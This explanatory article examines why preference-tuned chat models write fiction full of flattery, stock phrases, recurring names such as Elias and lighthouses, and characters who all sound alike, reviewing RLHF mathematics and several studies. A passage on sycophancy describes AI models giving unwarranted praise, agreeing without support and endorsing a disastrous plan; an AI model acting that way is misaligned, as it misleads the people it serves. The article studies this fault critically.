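# Flattery, verbal tics and uniform dialogue in fiction written by preference-tuned chat models

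## How chat models are trained, and three faults in their fiction

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer requests in conversation. People also use these models to write fiction. The fiction is fluent, but readers come to recognise three faults after a few stories. Characters flatter each other and back away from quarrels. Certain phrases and names recur. Characters also tend to talk alike, so readers cannot tell who is speaking without the speech tags.

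Here is a made-up exchange with all three faults. Mara has just found out that Daniel, her business partner, hid the firm's debts from her for a year.

> "You were trying to protect us," Mara said softly. "I see that now. Not everyone would have carried that alone."
>
> Daniel let out a breath he hadn't known he was holding. "And not everyone would have understood. That's what makes you remarkable."
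>
> "It was never about the money," she said. "It was about trust."
>
> "Then that's where we start," he said, and something shifted between them. "Together."

Daniel and Mara should be arguing in this scene, but they exchange compliments instead. The held breath, the thing that shifts and the "never about this, about that" construction are all stock. The two characters could swap last lines and nobody would notice. The complaint is that the same choices recur in story after story, whether or not the story has any use for them. A writer could defend any one of them, since Mara may be a forgiving woman and people do hold their breath. The main suspected cause of the repetition is the later stages of training.

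### From predicting words to answering requests

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a vast amount of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers at each step to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

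A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, which is all the training after the base model, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if the prompt came from a list of quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that replies "Paris".

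It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token, using the same method as before on different data.

Next comes preference tuning, which works from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second language model altered so that it puts out a single number for an answer. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

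P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will pick A half the time. If A scores 0.2 higher, the prediction rises to about 55 times in 100, and if A scores 1 higher, to about 73. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the prediction, as Lambert notes, because only the difference counts.

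The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. SFT corrects the model one token at a time, but the reward model gives a single score to the whole answer, even if it is a story of two thousand words. That score doesn't depend on the model's other stories, so the model isn't penalized for using the same name in all of them.

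Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. No program can check whether a quarrel in a story is believable, so this stage affects fiction only indirectly.

The Allen Institute for AI has published a whole sequence of this kind. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the institute released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. The main sequence goes from base model to SFT, then to direct preference optimization (DPO, a shortcut for preference tuning that the next part explains), then to RLVR. For the larger "Think" model, which reasons in writing before it answers, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Human taste affects this training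 indirectly. According to Lambert, the preferred answers in Olmo 3's comparison data came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a very small model in the same family.

Commercial laboratories disclose less about their training methods, which have become more complicated. By 2026 several developers were each training a group of specialist models and then teaching one final model to reproduce all their skills.

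### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a model were trained only to maximise reward, the best solution would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would be true even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Such a model would be useless for fiction because it would write the same story every time.

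Standard RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the model as SFT left it. The aim is to make the average reward, minus β times the distance from the starting model, as large as possible:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model in training has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the new probability of an answer divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, even if that means less reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023)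 gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of reward over β. Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the reward minus β times log(new/old) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability turns the log into the exponential in the formula.

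Two sentences show what it does. Suppose a prompt asks for one line about a woman who has had bad news, and the starting model is equally likely to write either of these:

> She let out a breath she hadn't known she was holding.
>
> She put the kettle on and said nothing.

Suppose also that raters like the breath slightly better and choose it 55 times in 100, which is a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 1, the tuned model writes the breath exp(0.2), or 1.22, times as often as the kettle, which matches the raters' odds of 55 to 45. With β at 0.1, the ratio is exp(2), about 7.4, and the breath appears in 88 of every 100 lines. With β at 0.05, it is exp(4), about 55, and the breath appears in 98. The tuned model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. A low β therefore amplifies any small, consistent preference in the ratings, including the preference for familiar wording that researchers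 call typicality bias.

Suppose the raters have no preference, but the starting model already wrote the breath four times as often as the kettle. GX-Chen and colleagues point out on their paper's project page that equal rewards preserve the starting ratio, so it stays at four to one whatever the value of β. With β at 0.1, the kettle's reward would have to be about 0.14 higher than the breath's for the model to write both equally often. A habit the model had before preference tuning can therefore survive it unchanged, even if no rater preferred it.

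Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that project page, argues that under common settings, such as a low β, the ideal solution is itself concentrated on very few answers, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce that result. The two positions are compatible because the penalty rules out total collapse in principle, but how much variety remains in practice depends on how large β is relative to the reward gaps.

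DPO has the same ideal solution. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the new and old probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Raters' choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels, and developers can train on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. But Lambert reports that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, lowering the rejected one more, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text that raters never compared.

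The kettle example simplifies in two ways. It treats one sentence as a complete answer, but in practice the score covers the whole story. It also describes the end point of ideal training, which actual training only approaches.

The formula has a more serious limit, because variety can disappear before preference tuning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from thirteen versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model, on fifteen tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Think line, SFT alone removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO a further 4%. In the Instruct line, which answers directly, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Think line's SFT examples came from only two teacher models. On the short-story task,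 the base model's sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones and either finished model's to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Olmo 3's final reinforcement stage has no distance penalty, so the formula does not describe it. These results cover only one small model family and short fiction, but they show that preference tuning is not the only cause of lost variety.

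Lambert, who has trained such models, gives a less mathematical explanation in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Style competes in training with helpfulness, clarity and honesty, which are easier to measure. Developers tune for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is, and averaging removes the quirks. People who produce training data often earn a fee per item, which gives them a reason to rush through dense text. This account is based on experience, not an experiment, but it suggests where small, consistent biases in the ratings might come from.

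### Telling the faults apart

The narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured is called mode collapse, in which a model's output shrinks to a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, borrowed the term from an older family of generative models to describe text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost the same reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?" and kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer prematurely in the same way. Janus first blamed RLHF, then added a correction that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, than in a model trained with RLHF.

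Uniform dialogue is separate from mode collapse, which concerns many answers to the same prompt. Character voice means the features of wording, rhythm and attitude by which a reader tells apart the speakers within a single story. A model could in principle repeat one story with six distinct voices, or write a new story every time and give all its characters the same voice. The RLHF formula predicts less variety across stories. Predicting that Mara and Daniel will sound alike requires the further assumption that whatever scores well in one character's dialogue scores well in everyone's. That is plausible, but only evidence from dialogue can settle it.

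The most careful definitions for recurring phrases come from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, their review of existing research and public discussion, collected no model output. It defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A frequent phrase is therefore not always a tic, since an author may deliberately have a detective say "one more thing" in every chapter as a catchphrase. The review proposes measuring both the share of responses in which a pattern occurs and the share in which it occurs and a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. A computer can calculate the first measure, but the second requires someone to read the passage. Length affects both, since a long chapter gives any phrase more chances to appear than a short reply does.

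Slop, a looser term, here means wording that appears far more often in model output than in comparable human text. Researchers usually express it as a ratio of the two frequencies, so the result depends on which human text they choose. The word "whispered", for example, is common in novels and rare in encyclopaedias. A researcher who compared a model's short stories with general web text would find that the model greatly overuses "whispered", but would find the same of nearly every human novelist. Wu and colleagues ask for a human baseline that matches the model's text in both register and purpose. For fiction, that surely means other fiction, preferably of the same sort, because ghost stories contain more whispering than courtroom dramas.

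Even with a matched baseline, a count of phrases cannot measure sycophancy, which is praise or agreement that the situation does not warrant. The review's signs of sycophancy are unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and giving way under pressure when nobody has offered new evidence. Identifying any of these requires comparing the words with the facts of the case, which a count does not do, so it can err in both directions. A model may open each reply with the same compliment and then firmly reject a false claim, in which case the compliment is a tic but the reply is sound. Or it may endorse a disastrous plan in one plain sentence that would not be on any list of stock phrases.

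The review's definition is hard to apply to fiction because it describes an assistant and its user. A story full of a courtier's compliments to his king may be very good, since flattery is part of the courtier's role. The model is at fault as author when it has characters praise or forgive each other although nothing in the plot has earned it. In the scene between Mara and Daniel, the word "remarkable" does not show this fault by itself. A reader has to know about the year of hidden debts to see that anything is wrong.

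## The lighthouse keeper named Elias

Repeated names are the easiest of these faults to measure, because a computer can count them without judging the plot. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, counted them in 20,000 stories. They give as typical a story that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced when asked to "write a story". In it, a man called Elias has kept a lighthouse for forty years, and every night he climbs 212 steps to tend a captured nebula that burns in place of a lamp.

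The other three models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the smaller Olmo 3 Think model. Each model received five wordings of the same bare request, such as "Tell me a story", a thousand times per wording. The stories total 12.8 million words and average about 640 words each. "Lighthouse" occurs in 51.2% of them and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Across the collection, 88.3% of the stories contain at least one word from a set of just eleven.

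### Where the eleven words come from

Hamilton and Mimno used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to copy the characters' first names, their professions and the settings from every story, and checked that each copied phrase occurred in the text. They split the phrases into single words and, for each story, kept the word in each category that was most common in the whole collection. They then dropped any word that fewer than two of the four models had used. After they removed incoherent entries, 663 words remained: 71 names, 345 professions and 247 locations.

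To shorten this list, they measured how many stories the words in each category cover as more words are added. The first few words cover many stories and later ones add little, and they used a statistical method called changepoint analysis to find where the curve bends. The words before the first bend are the core list, which has three names (Elias, Mara, Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor) and one location, the lighthouse. The next stretch of the curve adds 50 words, and 98% of the stories contain at least one of the resulting 61.

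Some core words, such as "baker", are so ordinary that finding one in a story isn't evidence of a pattern. But the headline figure doesn't depend much on "baker", because "keeper" occurs in 48.1% of the stories and each of the other six professions occurs in fewer than 7%.

The models differ little on the list as a whole, as the abstract reports, but they differ widely in the names they use. Each model except Claude has its own favourite. Gemini writes "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, about once in every 93. GPT-5.4-Mini writes "Mara" at almost the same rate, and Olmo writes "Elara" 6,626 times per million. Claude hardly uses any of the three. All four models write about lighthouses, Claude more than twice as often as any other, but the keeper named Elias appears mostly in Gemini's writing.

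The name also appears on books, where readers may not expect a chatbot. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) reports that Daniel May, a software engineer, found "Elias Thorne" on Amazon as the author of alternative-medicine cancer handbooks, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. According to Google's search statistics, people only began searching for the name in late 2025.

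### Searching the training data

The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on many stories about Elias. Hamilton and Mimno searched several kinds of text for such stories.

In a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels published from 2007 to 2021, "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words. It occurs about 900 times as often in the four models' stories. The name is also rare in amateur fiction. Of 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from premises posted by others, only 50 contain the name and 235 contain a lighthouse.

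The researchers then searched web text, which they could do only for Olmo 3 because its training data is public. The base model's data contains about 3.9 billion documents, most of which are not stories, so the researchers trained a small classifier to pick out fiction. On a test set it caught 98% of the fiction, though a quarter of what it labelled fiction was something else. Some core words were about twice as common in the web fiction as in the rest, but still far less common than in the models' stories.

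That left the post-training data, in which the same classifier found 78,958 stories. The table gives rates per million words. Its last column covers only Olmo's stories, because the other three models were trained on data that outsiders cannot inspect.

| Word | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Stories written by Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
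| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The three names are more common in the post-training stories than in any other source, with "Elias" appearing about 20 times as often as in novels. In Olmo's output, "Elias" is 17 times as common as in those stories, "Elara" 61 times and "lighthouse" 194 times.

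The data is still relevant, however. The three names come in the same order in both columns, but the gaps are wider in Olmo's own stories, where "Elara" is seven times as common as "Elias", compared with twice as common in the post-training stories. Three names are weak evidence that this is the amplification the preference-tuning formula predicts, and "lighthouse" doesn't fit the pattern. It is rarer than "Mara" in the data but 23 times as common as "Mara" in the output.

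The core words are even rarer when counted by story. Hamilton and Mimno count about 3,053 post-training stories with at least one core word, or 3.8%. Their breakdown by training stage adds up to 3,010, which fits 3.8% slightly better, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. The share is 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for the final reinforcement stage. Most of these stories (2,092) are still in the SFT data, because it contains most of the stories overall. The shares show that the words are more concentrated in the later stages' data, but measuring how far each stage changed the model would require stories written before and after it.

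### What the search leaves open

The search shows that Olmo does not simply reproduce the names and places in its training stories at the rates they appear there. Because of two gaps, it does not entirely rule out the training data as a cause.

Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the accepted answers in the preference pairs, so their count can't show whether training on the pairs would make a model favour "Elias". DPO learns from the contrast between the accepted answer and the rejected one. If the name were equally common in both, the pairs would have no particular effect on how often the model used it. But if it appeared much more often in accepted answers than in rejected ones, training would strongly favour it, even if the name were rare overall.

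The other gap is that the published counts don't separate vague requests from detailed ones. When the researchers sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons. People who want a story about a cartoon character presumably name the character. A model learns more about how to answer "write a story" from responses to equally vague requests, and those may be a small part of the data. If many of those responses feature lighthouses, Olmo could be following its examples quite closely.

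Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that alignment, the part of training meant to make a model behave acceptably, may steer Olmo away from adult content and copyrighted characters and towards the safest stories that remain. Some of the post-training stories contain toilet humour or adult material, which Olmo seldom produces. Hamilton and Mimno leave testing this conjecture to future work. Safety might explain why the model writes a narrow range of stories without explaining why it chooses a lighthouse, since plenty of harmless stories don't have one.

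Hamilton offered Cole a second conjecture, about how the habit spread between companies' models. WildChat is a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and 166 of them contain the name "Elias", some in the familiar lighthouse style. Hamilton argues that models trained on WildChat picked up the style, and that developers then used those models to write training data for newer ones. That would explain why rival companies' models all write about lighthouses. But 166 conversations in a million is very few, so something must have amplified the style. WildChat supplies about three quarters of the stories in Olmo's post-training data, and only around 3% of those contain a core word. The conjecture also doesn't explain why Claude writes about lighthouses but almost never uses the name.

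All four models in the experiment are small, chosen to get the most stories out of a $180 budget. Hamilton and Mimno mention that larger models in the same families behave similarly and that more complex prompts give similar results, but they publish no figures for either. They also worked only in English. The bare prompt is the most serious limit for anyone who writes fiction with these models, because the 88.3% describes what a model does when the user leaves everything to it, and a novelist who asks for a scene usually supplies the names and the place.

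### One plot for 236 countries

Software can block overused names while a model writes, but a keeper called Tobias, in a windmill, could still live through the same story. Whether the plots repeat is therefore a separate question. Before anyone counted how often lighthouses appeared, *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) found that stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often shared plot elements from one attempt to the next.

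Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked for national differences in stories written by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They asked it for a "1500 word potential Norwegian story", a "potential Angolan story" and so on for 236 countries, fifty times each, and collected 11,800 stories. The scenery changes with the country, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but the plot is mostly the same. Someone lives in or comes home to a small town or village, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a festival or some other community event.

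The titles repeat as well. Of the 50 American stories, 14 are called "The Last Train Home", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Romance is almost absent. Some of the Palestinian stories include serious conflict, but the plots keep returning to the festival. In one, soldiers drive villagers into a refugee camp, the heroine organises meetings and murals, protests spread around the world, and a peace agreement lets everybody go home.

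Rettberg and Wigers point out that this plot is very different from the Norwegian folk tales a reader might expect behind such stories. Askeladden, the hero of the best-known tales, leaves home, tricks his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never goes back to revive the village. The plot is closer to an American television film. They cite a *New York Times* count in which the heroine returned to her home town in 40% of 424 Hallmark movies.

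The claim that the stories share a single plot rests partly on extrapolation. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many other countries, finding that the stories from a country began to repeat after about ten. "Heart" and "village" were among the most common words in the whole collection, but word counts cannot identify a plot. Some stories differed, such as Indian ones whose heroine wants to leave the village and get an education. The prompt may also explain the similarity. A request for a "Norwegian story" practically invites folklore and heritage, so a model could respond with village festivals and still write quite different stories when the prompt names no country. Rettberg and Wigers leave that question open. Their data also comes from only one small model.

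### Telling people from models by plot alone

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, between human stories and stories that models wrote from detailed prompts. It started with 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each one into a prompt of up to 120 words that named at least one character or place and conveyed the situation and theme. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words, so they are much closer to real short fiction than the 640-word replies about lighthouses.

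To find out whether the stories could be told apart without their wording, the researchers reduced each one to answers to a fixed set of questions, which they call narrative features. One question, "Is resolution driven by protagonist's choices or external events?", has three possible answers. Another asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of how often the narrative jumps across time.

GPT-5.1 summarised 600 stories in a standard outline of characters, events, plot, setting and so on, compared the six versions written from each prompt, and proposed questions that would distinguish them. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, two human readers agreed with Gemini slightly more than with each other.

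For the main test, Russell and colleagues dropped 47 questions that depended on style and trained a classifier on the other 257. The classifier is a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On stories from prompts it had not seen, it separated human from model writing with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines the share of human stories the classifier finds with the share of its "human" labels that are correct, and macro-F1 averages that score with the matching one for model stories. Plain accuracy would be misleading because five in six stories came from models, so a classifier that always answered "model" would be right 83% of the time.

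A program that reads the actual text scores even higher, up to 99.9%, so plot questions aren't needed just to detect machine writing. The 93.2% matters because it shows that the difference goes beyond phrasing. Human stories in the collection run longer, but the score stayed at 93.2% when the researchers compared stories of matched length. When they had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple passages in 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

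Of the model stories, 79% have no subplots, compared with 57% of the human stories. The narrator comments outright on the theme in 77% of the model stories and 52% of the human ones. The protagonist's own choice settles the plot in 69% of the model stories and 46% of the human ones, and the ending comes through inner understanding or acceptance in 47% and 27%. Human authors more often leave the protagonist's choices morally mixed, in 59% of stories compared with 38% for the models. These are all differences of degree, since about half the human narrators also comment on the theme and most of the human stories also have no subplots.

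Models also differ from one another, though less. A second classifier, which identified each story's source as human or one of the five models, scored 68.4%, where guessing would give about 17%. Claude and GPT were the easiest models to recognise. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source, and its stories often have epilogues. GPT uses gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44–55% for the other sources. Gemini's stories tend to have bleak settings and tidy endings. The classifier often confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi with each other, and Kimi's stories had hardly any distinctive features.

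These portraits are probably less reliable than the contrast with human writing. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* quotes an earlier summary of the research that listed dream sequences as GPT's distinguishing habit, but the later version lists gossip instead.

Russell and colleagues also find that the human stories are more varied. Among the six stories written for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. This is partly because the human stories come from many authors, while each model is in effect one author with thousands of stories, and a single novelist who wrote that much would surely repeat a few things. That does less to explain why the five models, which come from five different companies, wrote stories that are on average much closer to each other's than to the human ones.

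### How much of the sameness comes from the prompt

This design has a weakness that the length and style checks don't address. The human authors wrote without prompts, and Gemini later wrote prompts from their finished stories, under instructions to convey each story's essence, theme and style. One prompt asks for a story about a bone specialist in a police investigation and specifies that the work ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". This gives the model the moral in advance, so if its narrator then spells the moral out, that is partly due to the prompt. The objection applies most strongly to the finding about explained themes. It is harder to see how the prompts would discourage subplots, except by not mentioning them.

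Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, left the human stories out of a re-analysis of the same collection for this reason, and measured how far the prompt makes the models resemble each other. The method compares two distances, based on 213 of the narrative features. One is the distance between two models' stories from the same prompt. The other is the distance between one model's story and the other model's stories from the three most similar prompts in the collection. The result is the proportion by which sharing the exact prompt brings the stories closer:

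RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The residual convergence index (RCI) was about 0.41, meaning that stories two models wrote from the same prompt were 41% closer than stories two models wrote from different but similar prompts. If models told the same plot whatever the prompt, both distances would shrink together and the index would be near zero. So the 41% measures similarity tied to the particular prompt, either because the prompt dictated it or because the models filled its gaps in the same way. Sedaghat Payam tried to separate these explanations by excluding the features most closely related to each prompt, and the index barely changed. But this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, which is hardly enough to decide between them.

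*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) offers a better comparison because its people and models started from the same prompts. The study used 44 premises from r/WritingPrompts for which people had posted stories of 200 to 300 words within fifteen minutes of each other, which left them little time to borrow from one another. Ten models wrote from the same premises, including large models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. This partly answers the doubts about small models and bare prompts, though these stories are even shorter than the lighthouse ones.

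Each comparison takes one story as a reference and determines which of two others has the more similar narrative. Most of the judgments came from an automatic method that used GPT-5 to break each story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, then compared those. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the method agreed with human judges 82% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86% of the time. When the reference came from one of the large models, another story by that model was usually judged more similar in between 80% and 90% of comparisons. When a human wrote the reference, another human's story was judged more similar in only 30.8%.

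A person's story was generally more similar to a model's version of the premise than to another person's. Human judges made only 11 comparisons of this kind, and in 8 they chose the model's story as the more similar one. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the large models write something close to the average of what people would write from a premise. A reader may find nothing odd about one such story, and would have to ask for several more to notice the resemblance between them.

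## Characters who speak with one voice

Repeated names and plots only become obvious across several stories, but a reader can notice uniform dialogue on a single page. One simple check is to cover the speakers' names and see whether the lines still give them away. Here are Mara and Daniel again, this time with separate voices:

> "How much?" Mara said.
>
> "Well, it rather depends how you count it, because some of that is really Peter's, and strictly speaking the van isn't—"
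>
> "Number, Daniel."
>
> "You haven't eaten, have you? I could do us some eggs."

Mara speaks two words at a time and never qualifies them. Daniel uses many qualifiers ("rather", "strictly speaking"), and his sentences run on until somebody stops him. He also avoids saying "debt" or naming a sum. The eggs are an example of subtext, in which a speaker's real purpose differs from the literal meaning of the line. Daniel offers supper because he is afraid to answer, which a reader can infer though neither character mentions it.

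*From stage to page* (2023), a study of fictional speech, draws on research going back to John Burrows's 1987 work on Jane Austen. That research suggests that the characters in a human author's text all share the author's habits but often have recognisable speech patterns of their own. The complaint about chat models therefore has to be that their characters differ less from one another than a human author's do.

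A voice also needs some consistency. If Daniel hedged in one sentence but talked like Mara for the rest of the book, he wouldn't have a voice of his own. A measure of distinctness therefore has to combine how much the characters differ from each other with how steadily each one keeps to a manner of speaking. But that manner doesn't have to be completely steady. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) mentions an earlier program that identified some characters from their word counts but struggled with the main character of *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, a novel in letters. That may be because the novel is about people who change their manner to suit whoever they are manipulating.

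### Scoring film scripts

Film scripts are a good place to look for this fault because they use dialogue to convey much of what a narrator would tell the reader in a novel. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) built CML-Bench, a set of automatic measures for scripts, using excerpts of 15 to 20 scenes from 100 well-regarded films. A language model summarised each excerpt in about 200 tokens. Eleven models then wrote scripts from each film's title and the summary of its excerpt.

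Most of the measures use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives 1 when they point in the same direction. The measure closest to character voice, which the researchers call character originality, has two parts:

originality = λ₁ · (1 − average similarity between characters) + λ₂ · average consistency within characters

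The weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one. For the first part, a small model, Gemma, picks out distinctive features of each character's speech, and a larger one, Qwen, writes an analysis of them. The program then compares the embeddings of those analyses. The second part compares a character's lines with one another.

The table gives the scores for dialogue and character. The "plain" column covers the eleven models with a basic prompt, and the "detailed" column covers the same models with CML-Instruction, the prompt Zheng and colleagues propose.

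| Measure | Human scripts | Models, plain prompt | Models, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring lines share a topic | 0.85 | 0.00–0.70 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Dialogue keeps to few topics | 0.85 | 0.00–0.59 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Creative language | 0.91 | 0.00–0.73 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Characters' emotional stability | 0.71 | 0.00–0.46 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Character originality | 0.28 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.11–0.26 |
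| Actions match stated intentions | 0.90 | 0.00–0.61 | 0.86–0.89 |

The scores in the plain-prompt column are weak evidence about voice. The scoring program has to find the scenes, names and lines before it can compare them, and it gives a zero if it can't find enough dialogue. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two prompts to this problem. CML-Instruction specifies a format with labelled parts and includes a short example, so the program can read the results.

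It is fairer to compare the human scripts with those written from the detailed prompt. Every model beats the human scripts on creative language and on keeping neighbouring lines to one topic, but none matches them on any of the three character measures. The best models come close on originality, scoring 0.26 against 0.28 for the human scripts. CML-Instruction tells the model to keep each character's voice consistent, but it doesn't require the characters to sound different from each other. The prompt also names the film, and if the film is famous, a model may have memorised how its characters talk. That would make its script look more distinctive than one about characters it had to invent.

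### Can a language model detect a voice?

The originality formula can give the same score to two casts with opposite faults, a weakness that better models wouldn't fix. With equal weights, a cast whose voices are nearly identical (similarity 0.9) but steady (consistency 0.4) scores 0.05 + 0.20, or 0.25. A cast with more distinct voices (similarity 0.6) that vary from line to line (consistency 0.1) scores 0.20 + 0.05, which is also 0.25. Similarity and consistency are therefore more useful as separate figures.

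The comparison between characters is also indirect, because it uses Qwen's analyses instead of the lines themselves. Two similar speakers will seem distinct if Qwen describes them in different terms. Qwen's own verbal tics could also lead it to describe everybody in the same way, which would make distinct speakers seem alike.

Some of the other measures penalise good dialogue. Daniel's answer about the eggs has nothing to do with Mara's question, so it lowers the score for neighbouring lines. A character who turns from charm to fury loses points for emotional stability, even if that turn is what makes him frightening. In a preliminary check, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assess an exchange from the comedy *Dumb and Dumberer* in which Harry explains that his mother is the tooth fairy and Lloyd is impressed. Gemini gave it zero for plot reasonableness because the characters treat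 the tooth fairy as real. But the exchange works because Harry and Lloyd are foolish enough to believe it.

To compare their scores with human judgment, Zheng and colleagues had ten people experienced in assessing narrative rate excerpts from five films from 0 to 5. The overall correlation with the benchmark was 0.80, but much of that probably comes from the wide gap between plain and detailed prompts. The correlation also can't validate the originality measure. In the comparison, the human scripts have a character score of 0.84, but their three character measures in the table above average 0.63. For the two Qwen and two DeepSeek models, the character score in the comparison equals the emotional stability score alone.

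The raters also scored the models above the professionals for character consistency, giving the human scripts 2.66 and the detailed-prompt scripts between 3.25 and 3.58. This may be because an excerpt from the middle of a film can seem inconsistent to someone who hasn't seen the beginning, while a model writes its excerpt to match a self-contained summary. Characters who all speak in the same steady voice could also score very well for consistency.

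### What screenwriters thought

Professional screenwriters reached the opposite verdict in *Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong and colleagues, 2025). More than twenty writers of Chinese television drama scored scripts without knowing who or what had written them. The 32 test scenes came from four series. For each scene, the models received an outline, the story so far, notes on tone, and character profiles that included personalities and relationships.

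On a 12-point scale, the scripts from the original series averaged 9.75, which counts as excellent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.95 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 6.69, both in or near the "acceptable" range. Lei and colleagues' own system scored 8.06. In this system, a Qwen model with extra training on novels and screenplays writes the scene as prose, and a second model turns the prose into a script. They report that their system made far fewer character errors, such as behaviour that didn't fit a character's motives, than Gemini did.

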